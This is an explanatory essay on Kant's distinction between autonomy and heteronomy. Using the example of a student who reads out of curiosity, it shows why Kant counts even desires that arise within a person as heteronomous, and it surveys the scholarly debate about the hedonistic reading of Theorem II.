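# Why internally generated desires still count as heteronomy on Kant's view

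## The puzzle and the terms Kant uses

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) based his moral philosophy on a distinction between autonomous and heteronomous wills. A will is autonomous when it gives itself the law it acts on, and heteronomous when some object it wants supplies the principle instead. Kant drew this distinction in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), now better known as the *Groundwork*, and defended it again in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). References to both books give the volume and page of the Prussian Academy's standard German edition, with G for the *Groundwork* and KpV for the *Critique*.

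Kant's notion of heteronomy includes both being ruled by someone else, such as a parent, a priest or a government, and acting on a desire of one's own that arose without anyone else's influence. Most people would expect the term to cover only the first kind of case.

### The student

Suppose a student reads until four in the morning because she enjoys finding things out and wants to know more. She has no exam coming, and nobody ordered or bribed her to read. Kant would say that when she acts on this desire, her will does not give itself the law.

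This sounds almost backwards to a modern reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains self-government as acting competently on desires and values that are in some sense one's own. By the best-known test, which comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own if she wholeheartedly wants it to be the one that moves her. The student easily passes this test, because she likes being someone whom curiosity keeps awake and has no reservations about it.

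Self-determination theory explains motivation through the needs for competence, relatedness and autonomy. Psychologists who use it would treat a pupil who works because she enjoys it as close to a model case of autonomy. *Future Time Orientation and Learning Engagement Through the Lens of Self-Determination Theory* (2022) counts doing something out of interest, for the pleasure of the activity itself, as a high degree of autonomy. *Relationships Between Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction, Regulations, and Behavioral Engagement in Mathematics* (2022) places such a pupil at the opposite end of its scheme from the least self-determined pupil, who works only for a reward or to avoid a threat.

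John Stuart Mill had already expressed the underlying thought when he wrote, in a sentence quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, that anyone who lacks desires of his own has no more character than a steam engine. Designers of learning machines now also speak of motivation from within, meaning a reward that the machine computes from its own learning and not from success at an assigned task, so the question about the student arises for machines as well.

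The puzzle arises partly because Kant and modern philosophers use "autonomy" for different things. Philosophers now separate moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, from personal autonomy, which a person can show in any part of life. But Kant and modern philosophers also disagree about what it takes for a person to govern herself. Kant holds that a desire can be entirely her own without amounting to her will governing itself. Whether he is right depends on what he means by a will and by its principles.

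### Desire, will, maxim, law

The faculty of desire is the broadest of Kant's terms. He defines it in a footnote to the preface of the *Critique of Practical Reason* (KpV 5:9) as a being's power to cause objects to exist by means of its ideas of them. A man uses this power when he thinks of a cup of tea and then makes one. Kant also explains there why the definition doesn't mention pleasure. Psychologists of the time commonly based desire on pleasure, and building that into the definition would make the highest principle of action depend on experience without argument. So Kant leaves it open whether pleasure always comes before desire or sometimes only follows it.

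A will, for Kant, is the power to act on principles one represents to oneself, rather than merely being moved. Everything in nature works according to laws, he writes at G 4:412, but only a rational being can act according to its *conception* of laws, that is, on principles. A stone falls in accordance with the law of gravity without any idea of it, whereas a woman who leaves her car at the pub because she has been drinking acts on a principle she has in mind.

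The student has a will in this sense, and she is using it. Pleasure does not simply cause her behavior. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, by contrast, read Kant as holding that people either act rationally or are merely caused to behave by non-rational forces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* calls that view implausible, since it implies that nobody ever wills an immoral act, and reports that most interpreters reject it. Only a will that is being used can be heteronomous in the sense that matters here, so the term does not apply to a stone.

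A maxim is the principle on which a person actually acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Kant gives its usual form: I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E. The student's maxim might be "When a subject interests me, I will go on reading in order to enjoy finding things out." She need not have said this to herself, but it is the policy that makes sense of what she is doing.

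A maxim is subjective only in the sense that it is the principle of the person who holds it. A practical law is a principle valid for every rational being, whatever that being happens to want. Kant's example at KpV 5:19 is a man who makes it his maxim to let no injury go unavenged, yet can see that this is only his own maxim and not a law. Even sensible advice can fail to be a law. It is correct and important to advise a man to work and save in youth so that he will not be in want when he is old, but this presupposes that he cares about his old age, and perhaps he expects other money or does not expect to grow old. The rule never to make a deceitful promise presupposes no such concern, so it can be a law.

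### What settles the will

Two people can act alike but hold the principle they act on for different reasons. The determining ground is Kant's term for what settles the will on a principle, that is, the reason a person adopts it. At G 4:397 Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. He keeps fixed prices because they are good for trade, so his determining ground is his own advantage. A neighbouring shopkeeper might keep the same prices because cheating is wrong. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them trade, and Kant doubts that introspection is much more reliable. At G 4:407 he allows that a secret impulse of self-love may lie behind what looks, even to the agent, like duty.

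Kant uses the old terms matter and form to distinguish kinds of determining ground. The matter of a principle is its object, the thing the person wants to bring about. The form is its fitness, or unfitness, to hold as a law for everyone. His example at KpV 5:27 is a man whose maxim is to increase his fortune by every safe means. The man is holding a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. The matter of his maxim is a larger fortune. To examine its form, he asks whether there could be a law that everyone may deny a deposit nobody can prove. There could not, because under such a law nobody would leave deposits.

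Every principle has both matter and form, so Kant classifies principles by which of the two is the reason for adopting them. A person adopts a material principle because she already desires some object, and a formal principle because it is fit to be a law for everyone. Kant's test at KpV 5:21 is whether the desire for the object comes before the rule and is the condition of making it one's principle. By this test, the student's principle is material. She has a policy of reading on because she enjoys finding things out, and if the enjoyment stopped for good, she would have no reason left to keep the policy.

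Her enjoyment also makes her desire an inclination. In the note at G 4:413, Kant explains inclination as the dependence of desire on sensation and says that it always indicates a need. His later *Metaphysics of Morals* adds that it is habitual. An inclination is therefore a habitual desire that rests on feeling, such as the smoker's desire for a cigarette after lunch, or the student's desire for the next chapter if a week without books leaves her restless. The term does not imply anything base, and Kant applies it to sympathy and the love of honour.

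The same note distinguishes two ideas that English does not clearly separate. A person can *take an interest* in an action because of the principle behind it, or she can *act from interest*, because the object of the action is pleasant to her. When she acts from interest, she uses reason only to work out how to satisfy her inclination.

### Imperatives and autonomy

Human beings do not always do what reason recommends, so principles of reason take the form of imperatives for them, expressed with an "ought". A hypothetical imperative states what a person ought to do given an end she has set herself. An example is "If you mean to understand chapter nine, you ought to work through chapter eight first." As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, she must have willed the end, since a passing wish to understand chapter nine would not make it irrational to skip chapter eight. Hypothetical imperatives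 do not depend on whether the end is good. Kant remarks at G 4:415 that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are, as instructions, of equal value.

A categorical imperative commands an action without reference to any further end. The grammar of a sentence does not show whether an imperative is categorical or hypothetical. "Do not make lying promises" sounds categorical, but if the reason behind it is that liars lose their credit, it has an unstated condition, "if you want to keep your credit." Kant notes at G 4:420 that a hypothetical imperative no longer binds us once we give up the purpose it serves. The student is released from the imperative about chapter eight if she loses interest in chapter nine. Nobody can escape a categorical imperative by ceasing to want something, which is why Kant calls only categorical imperatives laws.

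An imperative that depends on an end is hypothetical however widely people share that end. Kant thinks that all human beings want to be happy by natural necessity, yet he still classes advice about happiness as hypothetical.

At G 4:440 Kant defines an autonomous will as one that is "a law to itself", whatever the things it wants happen to be like. A political comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia helps explain the first half of this definition. A state is autonomous when its laws express the will of its own citizens rather than that of an occupying power. The comparison is less helpful with the second half, which decides the student's case. No outside power imposes her maxim on her, but the maxim depends on a property of what she wants, namely that finding things out is pleasant to her. A will that takes its principle from such a property is not, in that principle, a law to itself.

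A second student has the same book and the same lamp, but she reads on because she has concluded that she could not will that everyone let their abilities go to waste. Kant reasons this way at G 4:423, where he says that a rational being necessarily wills the development of its faculties. The argument is shaky. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that nobody has the time or energy to develop every talent, and that rationality seems to require only a judicious choice among them. But the comparison depends on the form of her reason: she holds her principle because it is fit to be a law. She may enjoy the book as much as the first student does.

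### Two misreadings

Kant does not think the first student is doing something wrong, or that she ought to be rid of her curiosity. He permits any action consistent with the autonomy of the will (G 4:439), and reading late is consistent with it unless she has promised to be somewhere at eight. He also holds that we have an indirect duty to secure our own happiness, because miserable people are more tempted to neglect their duties (G 4:399). He says we need not renounce happiness, only leave it out of account when duty is in question (KpV 5:93).

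Some of Kant's harsher passages count against an entirely relaxed reading of him. At KpV 5:33 he writes that a maxim resting on a desired object is opposed to the moral disposition, even if the resulting action conforms to the law. But he has in mind a case where the object enters the practical law as the condition of its possibility, so that what someone is bound to do depends on what he wants. The student would be in that position if she left a sick flatmate unattended and justified it by saying that the book was good. If she would have closed the book and gone to help, she follows her inclination only within a limit that doesn't come from the inclination itself.

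G 4:428 is even more awkward, because Kant says there that every rational being must wish to be wholly free of inclinations. No reading fully explains that sentence away. But it is part of an argument that the objects of inclination are valuable only so long as somebody has the inclination, and wishing to be without inclinations is very different from having a duty to get rid of them. Eight years later, in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (6:58), Kant called natural inclinations good, considered in themselves, and said that trying to root them out was both futile and blameworthy. His attitude to inclinations seems to have been unsettled. His account of autonomy does not depend on that attitude, because it concerns the role an inclination can play when a person adopts a principle, and a person can have any number of inclinations without letting them play that role.

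Kant calls it undeniable that every volition has an object, and therefore a matter (KpV 5:34). It is therefore also a misreading to say that the autonomous will wants nothing, and critics who object that such a will would have nothing to do are attacking a view Kant does not hold. He denies only that the object must be the determining ground. His example is the happiness of other people. A man of sympathetic temperament may aim at it because he feels a need to see others happy, and then his principle holds only for those who feel the same need. Someone else may aim at it because he wants his own happiness, sees that he could not will a law under which each person pursued only his own, and widens his maxim to include the happiness of others. He has the same aim as the sympathetic man, but in his case the form of law is a reason "for adding this matter to the will, not for presupposing it".

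Both students want to know what is in the next chapter, and both have learned the same amount by morning. For Kant, the question is why each student adopts the principle of reading on. The first adopts it because she happens to enjoy finding things out.

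## Heteronomy: when the object gives the law

Kant calls the condition of the first student's will heteronomy. The Kant scholar Richard McCarty explains in About the Groundwork's *Autonomy and Heteronomy* (2016) that "autonomy" was a purely political word, used of nations free from conquest, until Kant applied it to persons and introduced "heteronomy" as its opposite. In Kant's usage, an object that a person wants can govern the person's will as a conqueror governs a nation.

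### The definition

Kant defines heteronomy in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (G 4:441) as what results whenever the will looks for its law anywhere except in the fitness of its own maxims to be universal laws. Such a will "goes out of itself", in Thomas Abbott's translation, and seeks the law in a property of one of its objects. The will then gets its law from the object, through the object's relation to it, instead of giving the law to itself.

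When Kant says that the will "goes out of itself," he means that it goes outside the will, though not necessarily outside the person. The first student consults nobody when she adopts her policy of reading on, but she relies on the fact that finding things out is pleasant, and for Kant this already takes her will out of itself. Kant's sentence also describes the will as doing the seeking. Heteronomy is a way of choosing a principle, and it can occur without anything overpowering the will.

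An object, even one far outside a person, gives her the law only through something in her. A free opera ticket gives no rule to a man who can't stand singing, unless it serves some other wish of his, perhaps to be seen at the opera or to make money by selling the ticket. A bribe works through the official's own wish for money, just as chapter nine works through the student's own wish to understand it. Both cases fit Kant's definition of heteronomy in the same way, though most people would call the bribe an external influence and the curiosity an internal one. This partly explains why Kant doesn't think a desire's internal origin makes acting on it autonomous.

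Kant adds that the relation between the object and the will may rest on inclination "or on representations of reason". Suppose a man has no taste for study but judges that an educated mind is more perfect than an uneducated one, and studies in order to have one. Although reason supplied the idea of his object, Kant thinks it can produce only a hypothetical imperative, which tells the man that he ought to study because he wants something else. Kant says that in such a case reason merely administers an interest that is not its own.

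In the same passage, Kant requires practical reason to disregard objects enough that they have no influence on the will. The commentary *Kant on the Foundation of Morality* calls this an overstatement, since someone with a duty to help the needy could not choose between giving a poor man bubble gum and giving him a decent job if she had to ignore the results. The objection is fair to Kant's sentence, but it doesn't refute the definition. She can compare results when she decides how to help and still have adopted the principle of helping because it is fit to be a law.

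Scholars also disagree about what "heteronomous" describes. Christine Korsgaard applies it to motivation and action, so that a woman who pays her taxes to avoid a penalty acts heteronomously but would act autonomously if she paid because it is right. Thomas Hill replies that Kant never spoke of actions in this way, and that doing so wrongly suggests that people lack autonomy whenever they act on innocent desires. McCarty agrees with Hill and argues that G 4:441 states what makes a principle heteronomous, since Kant is criticising earlier moral theories there and already distinguished actions done from duty from those done from inclination. McCarty concludes that acting from desire is not the same as heteronomy.

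This would help the student less than it seems to. Kant's sentence is about a will that does not give itself the law, and her will has adopted a principle that fits the description. Both her principle and her will in adopting it are heteronomous, whether or not the word also applies to the hours she spends reading. This does not imply that she was unfree to shut the book.

### The further-law argument

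At G 4:441 Kant simply asserts that the object gives the law in such cases. He argues for it at G 4:444, in a very compressed paragraph that is easier to follow in steps:

1. A person holds the principle that she ought to do A because she wants B. The student holds that she ought to read on because she wants the pleasure of finding things out.
2. The thought of doing A does not then settle her will by itself. The expected effect of doing A settles it.
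3. A matters to her only because she wants B, so there must be a further law in her by which she wants B.
4. This further law depends on her constitution, that is, on how the thought of such an object affects a being with her sensibility, or with her understanding and reason.
5. Her constitution belongs to nature, so it is really nature that gives the law.
6. We can know a law of this kind only from experience. It is therefore contingent and cannot be a practical law.
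7. The will does not give this law to itself either. In Wood's translation of Kant, "an alien impulse gives it by means of the subject's nature".

In step 4, Kant lists inclination and taste, but also understanding and reason, whose use is, in Abbott's translation, "by the peculiar constitution of their nature attended with satisfaction". Wood's notes show that Kant revised this clause. The first edition of 1785 connected understanding and reason with perfection in general and did not mention satisfaction in using them. That wording fits philosophers who based morality on perfection, while the revision fits the student almost exactly. She enjoys using her mind because human minds happen to work that way, and some other creature might reason just as well and find it tedious.

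Kant also remarks that the further law in step 3 needs an imperative to restrict the maxim. *Kant on the Foundation of Morality* explains this as a second law that ties the agent to the first imperative. This second law would have to command her both to desire the object and to will her maxim according to the moral standard. A simpler reading is that a law of nature settles what she wants but leaves open whether she ought to act on it. If someone asks her why she should go by the pleasure of finding things out, she can mention something else she wants, but the same question applies to that. She will end either with something she just happens to want or with an imperative that does not depend on her wants.

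Steps 6 and 7 are separate conclusions. The student can readily accept step 6, because she never thought that every rational being must read until four in the morning. Contingency is a defect in a proposed foundation for morality, which is Kant's subject in this part of the book, but not in a private policy. Step 7 does matter to her, because it implies that she does not give the policy to herself.

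### Whether a law of my nature is a law I give

The obvious objection to step 7 is that the student's nature is her own, so she gives any law that her nature gives. Kant moves from "my nature gives it" to "I do not give it" in a single sentence, but the inference is not valid without the premise that the "I" who gives laws is not the natural being with this constitution.

In *Kant on Autonomy of the Will*, Janis Schaab draws on Karl Ameriks to explain this premise. The freedom Kant ties to autonomy requires more than freedom from manipulation and compulsion. No empirical cause may determine the will, including the parts of a person's nature that we ordinarily take to express who she is. The student's curiosity is therefore alien to her will, even if it is highly characteristic of her.

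Schaab then asks what "self" means in "self-legislation". It might mean the concrete human being, with her history and tastes. This reading would suit philosophers like Frankfurt, and it would make the student the author of her own law. It might instead mean what Kant calls the noumenal self, the person considered as a being with pure practical reason, a nature she shares with every other rational being. Or it might not refer to any self, and mean only that the moral law has authority of itself, without presupposing anything else. Schaab thinks Kant rules out the concrete human being, because the moral law could hardly bind unconditionally if the self subject to it had also made it.

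That is a good reason for denying that the concrete human being gives the *moral* law, but a much weaker one for denying that she gives herself a policy of reading late, which nobody expects to bind unconditionally and which she is free to drop the next morning. A critic could accept everything Kant says about morality and still hold that in private matters people govern themselves by following their natures.

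Many Kantians answer, Schaab reports, that the moral law is the constitutive principle of willing, meaning a principle one must be guided by in order to be willing at all. Korsgaard illustrates the idea with house-building. Someone who isn't trying to make a structure that keeps out the weather is not building a house, and someone who leaves holes in the roof is building one badly. Beauty, by contrast, matters only if the builder cares about it. If fitness to be a law is to willing what shelter is to house-building, then the will gives itself this principle in a clear sense, because any being has it simply by having a will. The enjoyment of discovery is more like beauty, since a being could have a will without it. A principle that rests on this enjoyment is therefore "alien" roughly in the sense that it comes from something willing does not require, even though the enjoyment is the person's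 own.

This answer supplies the missing premise, but it depends on the claim that willing as such involves the moral law, which Kant's critics deny. Kantians also disagree about whether the law is constitutive of every kind of practical reasoning or only of its purest part.

The word "law" is also used in two senses. The further law in step 3 is a law of nature, which describes what beings like the student want, while step 7 concerns a principle to act on. A regularity in nature prescribes nothing, and the student has a principle only because she adopts one. Similarly, a village council might resolve to plant whatever suits the soil. The soil then determines whether the village grows barley or rye, but the council decided to go by the soil. Kant would say that the council has let something else determine the crop, while a defender of the student would say that the council is plainly governing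 itself. They agree about what happened but disagree about whether adopting one's own principles is enough for self-government. Kant holds that the ground for adopting them must also come from the will.

### Kant's table of rival principles

Kant thought that every earlier moral philosopher had based morality on heteronomy. In the *Groundwork* he discusses four of the foundations they proposed. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (KpV 5:40) he adds two more and lists all six in a table of "practical material principles of determination". He calls a principle subjective if it comes from experience and objective if it rests on a concept of reason.

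| | External | Internal |
|---|---|---|
| **Subjective** | Education (Montaigne) | Physical feeling (Epicurus) |
| | The civil constitution (Mandeville) | Moral feeling (Hutcheson) |
| **Objective** | The will of God (Crusius and other theological moralists) | Perfection (Wolff and the Stoics) |

Kant's table classifies theories of morality, but each basis it lists could also be a person's reason for adopting a principle. The theory he links with the French essayist Montaigne bases morality on education, so that a man keeps his promises because his parents and teachers brought him up to keep them. A student who reads because her parents raised her to read has a reason of this kind. The theory he links with the satirist Bernard Mandeville bases morality on the political order, and the corresponding example is a student who reads because the state makes her go to school. Most people would recognise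 both examples as heteronomy, since other people supply the principle. Kant does not refute either theory separately.

Kant assigns the foundation of physical feeling to Epicurus, the Greek philosopher of pleasure. The first student belongs in this cell if Kant is right to class the pleasures of the mind with those of the body. Kant's main complaint at G 4:442 is that a morality of happiness puts the motives to virtue and to vice in the same class and only teaches people to calculate better, so that an honest man and a swindler would differ just in how they calculate.

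Francis Hutcheson held that people have a moral sense, a special feeling by which they approve of virtue directly. A student guided by it would read because diligence gives her a feeling of approval. Kant treats this theory with more respect, because on this view we value virtue for its own sake and not for what we gain from it. But he objects that feelings differ endlessly in degree from one person to the next, so they cannot supply a common standard, and nobody can judge for others by his own feelings. At KpV 5:38 he adds that the theory is circular. A man who is pleased at having done right must already care about doing right, so his idea of duty cannot come from that pleasure.

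Perfection, the foundation Kant ascribes to the German rationalist Christian Wolff and to the Stoics, is the most instructive case. Because it is both internal and rational, it is the rival most likely to turn out to be autonomy under another name. Kant says at G 4:443 that he would choose it over moral feeling, since it at least brings the question before the court of pure reason, although it decides nothing there. *Kant on the Foundation of Morality* points out that a person told simply to be perfect cannot derive any practical rule from the instruction.

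Kant goes further in the *Critique*. He writes that perfection, as an inner quality of a human being, is nothing but talent and the skill that strengthens it, which make a person fit for all sorts of purposes. But she must already have ends before this fitness is of any use to her, and according to Kant, an end that comes before the rule is always empirical. Her talents can then move her only through the advantages she expects from them. The second student develops her abilities because she could not will that everyone neglect theirs, whereas a follower of Wolff develops them because a perfected mind is attractive. For Kant, this difference is enough to put the follower's principle in the table and keep the student's out of it.

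Kant ascribes to the theologian and philosopher Christian August Crusius the view that morality is founded on the will of God. Kant argues at G 4:443 that we have no direct acquaintance with God's perfection, so we must build our idea of it from our own concepts, chiefly that of morality. Deriving morality from that idea would then be circular. If we leave morality out of the idea, we are left with a will that desires glory and dominion and has terrible power to enforce them, and a system built on that would be opposed to morality. *Kant on the Foundation of Morality* supports the circularity argument with an example: if someone suggested that God commands the sacrifice of children as worship, we would reject the suggestion on moral grounds that we already had.

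Kant's claim that the table covers every possible case except his own formal principle is doubtful. Schaab mentions the intuitionist W. D. Ross, who held that some acts are right or wrong as a matter of "the fundamental nature of the universe", whatever anyone wants, and who denied that the will is a law to itself. Such duties are objective and external, but they do not come from the will of God, and Ross would not agree that they are hypothetical. Kant could answer that facts about the universe move a person only if she cares about them, which would make the imperative hypothetical. But this assumes that things outside the will can move it only through a desire, which Ross need not accept.

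The columns matter more to the student's case than the claim to completeness. If heteronomy meant control from outside, the internal column would be empty, but Kant puts half of his examples there: pleasure, moral feeling and perfection. Both columns list forms of heteronomy, and autonomy appears in neither. Defending the student by pointing out that her motive comes from within therefore shows only which column the motive belongs in.

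### Heteronomy in nature

Kant also applies the word to natural causes. At G 4:446 he calls natural necessity "a heteronomy of efficient causes", because in nature something else always determines a cause to act. A billiard ball, for example, moves another ball only if something has set it moving. In About the Groundwork's *Freedom of the Will* (2015), McCarty explains that Kant thinks a cause acts through a power of its own, but a law must connect the use of that power with a particular effect, since otherwise the effect would be random. A cause is heteronomous when this law comes from elsewhere. Every natural cause is heteronomous in this sense, including a falling stone, which has no will and adopts no principles.

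Kant uses the word in another sense at G 4:452–453. He says that a human being can consider himself from two standpoints. As an intelligence, he is under laws based on reason alone. As part of the world of sense, he is under natural laws, and if he were only that, all his actions would follow the natural law of desires and inclinations, "the heteronomy of nature". Kant repeats the thought in the *Critique* (KpV 5:43). Heteronomy in this sense belongs to a whole person considered from one standpoint, so McCarty calls it a "global" characterisation, which does not change from one action to the next.

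Both nights of reading have causes when considered as events in nature. A psychologist might trace the second student's sense of duty to a strict grandmother as readily as the first student's curiosity to a lively temperament. The heteronomy of nature therefore cannot distinguish the two students. They differ only in heteronomy of the will, which depends on the ground on which each holds her principle.

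Confusing these senses leads to a famous objection, which Henry Sidgwick raised in 1888. He argued that if only autonomous conduct is free, people who act heteronomously are not free, and so nobody is responsible for doing wrong. The usual reply is that autonomy is a capacity, which people keep even when they act on inclination. McCarty finds this unconvincing, arguing that self-legislation is no more a capacity than self-nomination is, and would rather give up the notion of heteronomous action altogether. But Sidgwick's conclusion follows only if a heteronomous principle acts on a person the way natural necessity acts on a stone. The first student adopted her principle, and on Kant's view she could have declined to.

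Step 5 of the argument at G 4:444 still connects the senses. When the student makes the pleasure of learning her reason for acting, she adopts a principle of doing what the natural law of her desires already inclines her to do. A creature that belonged only to the world of sense would follow the same law without adopting any principle.

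## Material principles: why Kant puts them all in one class

At G 4:444 Kant takes a single principle and asks where its law comes from. In the first chapter of the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he argues about all material principles at once, in a series of numbered theorems. In Theorem I (KpV 5:21) he denies that a material principle can be a practical law. In Theorem II (5:22) he adds that all material principles belong to self-love, and in Theorem IV (5:33) he calls dependence on them heteronomy. If he is right on all three points, a student who reads because she enjoys finding things out and a woman who helps a friend because she is fond of him both act on principles of the same class as a glutton's.

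The Project Gutenberg text of the *Critique* uses the heading "Theorem II" twice. The theorem about matter and form is really Theorem III.

### Theorem I: a material principle cannot be a law

Kant's proof takes two short paragraphs. In steps, it runs:

1. A person holds a material principle because she already desires some object.
2. Her choice then depends on the idea of the object and on a relation between that idea and herself, which moves her to bring the object about.
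3. This relation is pleasure in the object's becoming real.
4. Nobody can know ahead of experience whether the idea of a given object will bring pleasure, pain or neither.
5. The principle therefore rests on experience.
6. Rational beings need not all be susceptible to the same pleasures, or to the same degree.
7. A practical law must hold with a necessity that reason can recognise without experience.
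8. A material principle can therefore be a maxim for someone who has the right susceptibility, but it cannot be a law.

The student could not have worked out from the concept of algebra that it would please her. She had to try it, and someone with an equally good mind may have tried it and been bored. The one pleasure people do seem able to predict without experience is that of getting whatever they turn out to want, but they cannot act on the principle "do whatever will satisfy you" until experience has shown them what satisfies them.

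Kant says that such a principle is not a law even for the person who holds it. The student's principle is a standing plan rather than a law she gives herself, because it applies to her only while her taste lasts, and she has to wait and see how long that is.

Step 3 may be a psychological claim that an agreeable feeling lies behind every desire of this kind, or it may only name whatever it is in a person that makes the idea of an object move her. Kant's definition of pleasure in the preface (5:9) suggests the second reading. He calls pleasure the idea of an object's or action's agreement with "the subjective conditions of life", and he explains these conditions in terms of the power to bring objects about, without mentioning any particular sensation. If step 3 only introduces a name, it is harmless, and the rest of the argument for Theorem I still works.

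### If everyone wanted the same thing

An obvious objection to Theorem I is that some desires are universal. Kant himself says that every finite rational being necessarily wishes to be happy (5:25), and a principle based on such a desire would seem to hold for everyone.

Part of Kant's answer is that people who all want to be happy agree on very little. Happiness is only a general name for what satisfies a person, which depends on that person's own feelings. A man might be happy on a farm where his sister would be miserable. Both want to be happy, but no rule about farming follows for both of them. Even one person's idea of happiness changes as her needs change.

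Wanting the same object does not guarantee harmony either. At 5:28 Kant gives the example of Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V, who both wanted Milan. Francis reportedly said that he wanted what his brother Charles wanted.

These points don't apply to every desire. Two people can learn the same theorem without taking it from each other, so a universal love of learning would not bring people into conflict. Kant's main argument, in Remark II (5:25–26), covers this case. He supposes that all finite rational beings agree completely about what pleases and pains them, and about how to get the one and avoid the other. Even then, he argues, the principle of self-love could not be a practical law, because the agreement itself would be "only contingent".

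Suppose every finite rational being enjoyed finding things out. A policy of continuing to read would then suit all of them, but it would not follow that any of them ought to adopt it. Each would still hold the policy because of her own enjoyment. If a creature who reasoned well but had no curiosity were born later, the policy would give it no reason to read, and its indifference would not be a mistake in reasoning.

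Kant compares this with natural science, where counting cases is not enough to establish a law. He says we call a regularity in nature a law only if we know it a priori, that is, independently of experience, or if we suppose that we would know it that way with deeper insight, as he thinks we do with the laws of chemistry. Even if people cannot help wanting what they want, Kant holds that this necessity is merely physical, like that of yawning when we see others yawn. If everyone yawned at the sight of a yawn, it would not follow that anyone ought to. He says it would be better to admit that there are no practical laws at all, only advice in the service of our desires, than to treat principles based on desire as laws.

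The wish for happiness is still a hard case, because Kant thinks every finite rational being necessarily has it, and it is unclear how such an agreement could be contingent. Human beings wish to be happy because they have needs, and a rational being without needs would not have this wish. The wish is therefore necessary by nature, and Kant says that what is necessary in this way can still be contingent as a practical principle. At 5:37 he adds that it would be foolish to command people to seek their own happiness, since nobody commands what everyone already infallibly wants.

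A desire is therefore "contingent" if a being does not have it simply by being rational. Darwall says in *History of Modern Ethics*, a set of lecture notes on the *Critique*, that Kant has to rely on the point that no contingent desire can be common to every being capable of acting on practical reason. Taken strictly, that is more than Kant needs. Even if every existing rational being had a certain desire, it would still be contingent as long as having it was no part of being rational.

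### Theorem II: all material principles belong to self-love

Theorem I leaves open what material principles have in common apart from not being laws. A miser's principle and a devoted nurse's might both fall short of being laws and otherwise have nothing to do with each other. Kant closes this gap in Theorem II:

1. When pleasure at the idea of a thing's existence produces a desire for it, the pleasure depends on how things affect the person, so it belongs to feeling and not to understanding.
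2. Such pleasure moves her only through the agreeable sensation that she expects from the thing's actual existence.
3. Happiness is a rational being's consciousness of agreeableness throughout its whole life, and the principle of self-love makes happiness the supreme determining ground.
4. Every material principle places its determining ground in the pleasure or pain that a person expects from some object.
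5. All material principles are therefore of one kind and belong to self-love.

In step 2 Kant moves from pleasure at the *idea* that something will exist to pleasure that a person expects *from* its existence. The two often go together, as when a hungry man thinks about lunch, but a person can have the first without expecting the second. A dying father takes out life insurance because the thought that his daughter will be provided for pleases him. He expects no agreeable sensation from this actually happening, because he will be dead by then. He may get some comfort now from having signed the papers, but that comfort depends on his already caring what happens to her.

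The step from an expected pleasure to happiness also needs revision. At G 4:399 Kant describes a man with gout who decides to enjoy what he likes and put up with the consequences. This man acts on an expected pleasure, but he does not make the agreeableness of his whole life his supreme ground, since he is prepared to spoil a good deal of it for a meal. Perhaps Kant means only that this man and the prudent man both decide by expected agreeableness, and that the prudent man looks further ahead. On that reading the man with gout is consistent with the theorem, but the father is still a counterexample.

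### The dispute over hedonism

Psychological hedonism is the theory that people ultimately aim only at their own pleasure and at avoiding their own pain. Theorem II seems to commit Kant to this theory for every motive except the moral one. Vazquez (2025) reports in *Kant's Rejection of Stoic Eudaimonism* that most scholars read him this way, and that Kant counts even a principle requiring radical altruism as egoistic if it is heteronomous. Griffiths (1991) writes in *Kant's Psychological Hedonism* that, for Kant, a human being considered as an object of experience is thoroughly hedonistic.

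We can test the readings on a case in which a woman's friend rings at eleven at night because his car has broken down forty miles away in the rain. She would much rather stay in bed, but she goes. She isn't thinking about duty or pleasure. If asked why she was going, she would say that he was stuck.

A hedonist could say that she wants to stop worrying about him, or to avoid feeling guilty in the morning. But suppose she could take a pill that would erase the call from her memory and give her a contented night's sleep, sparing her the worry, the guilt and the drive. She would refuse it, because it would leave him standing in the rain. The hedonist might reply that she finds the very thought of leaving him there unpleasant. No doubt she does, but this is displeasure at an idea, which moves her now, whereas step 2 of Theorem II requires a pleasure that she expects to obtain.

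Kant argues for treating all such motives as quantities of one thing. At 5:23 he describes a man who turns away a beggar whom he would usually enjoy helping, because he has just enough money for the theatre. Kant asks how the man could compare the strength of the two motives and prefer the greater if they had no common measure. Darwall finds this argument curious and almost offensive, and thinks Kant could drop the whole psychology without losing anything central. The argument is weak. A mother with one free evening can choose between her son's concert and her daughter's match without converting both into amounts of her own enjoyment. She has to judge which matters more to her that night, but it doesn't follow that what matters in each case is a feeling.

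Vazquez names a 1989 paper by the philosopher Andrews Reath as an early challenge to the hedonistic reading. Reath's main point was that pleasure can help explain how someone comes to have a desire without being what she desires. Joseph Butler, an English bishop and moral philosopher, made a similar point about desire in general in the 1720s, observing that a hungry man wants food and that eating pleases him because he wanted it. If Reath is right, Kant can say that the woman's fondness for her friend involves pleasure in his welfare and still agree with her that she set out because he was stuck. She wants him to get home. Kant's description of sympathetic people at G 4:398 fits this reading quite well. He says that they find an inner pleasure in spreading joy and have no further motive of vanity or self-interest.

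In a 2005 reply to Reath, Johnson defended the traditional reading, on which Kant recognises only moral motives and egoistic, hedonistic ones, and argued that Reath's alternative is untenable. Much in the *Critique* supports the traditional reading. One piece of evidence is step 2 of Theorem II. Another is Kant's statement at 5:23 that a man whose will rests on expected agreeableness cares only how great it is, how long it lasts, how easily he can get it and how often it can be repeated. This statement describes how the man deliberates, not only where his desires come from. It fits the woman looking for her coat poorly, because she has not asked herself how long any agreeable feeling will last.

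The dispute continues. In *Kant's Will at the Crossroads* (2022), Jens Timmermann defends the hedonistic reading and describes expected pleasure as the single "volitional currency" in which people weigh their non-moral options. On his view, when someone wants a thing for the sake of pleasure but does not take the known means to it, she has either misjudged the means or come to find something else more appealing. Reath (2024), reviewing the book, replies that this is plausible for making good coffee but much less so for hard cases. Someone may clearly believe that a difficult course of action would make her happier and still not take it, out of weakness, distraction or indecision.

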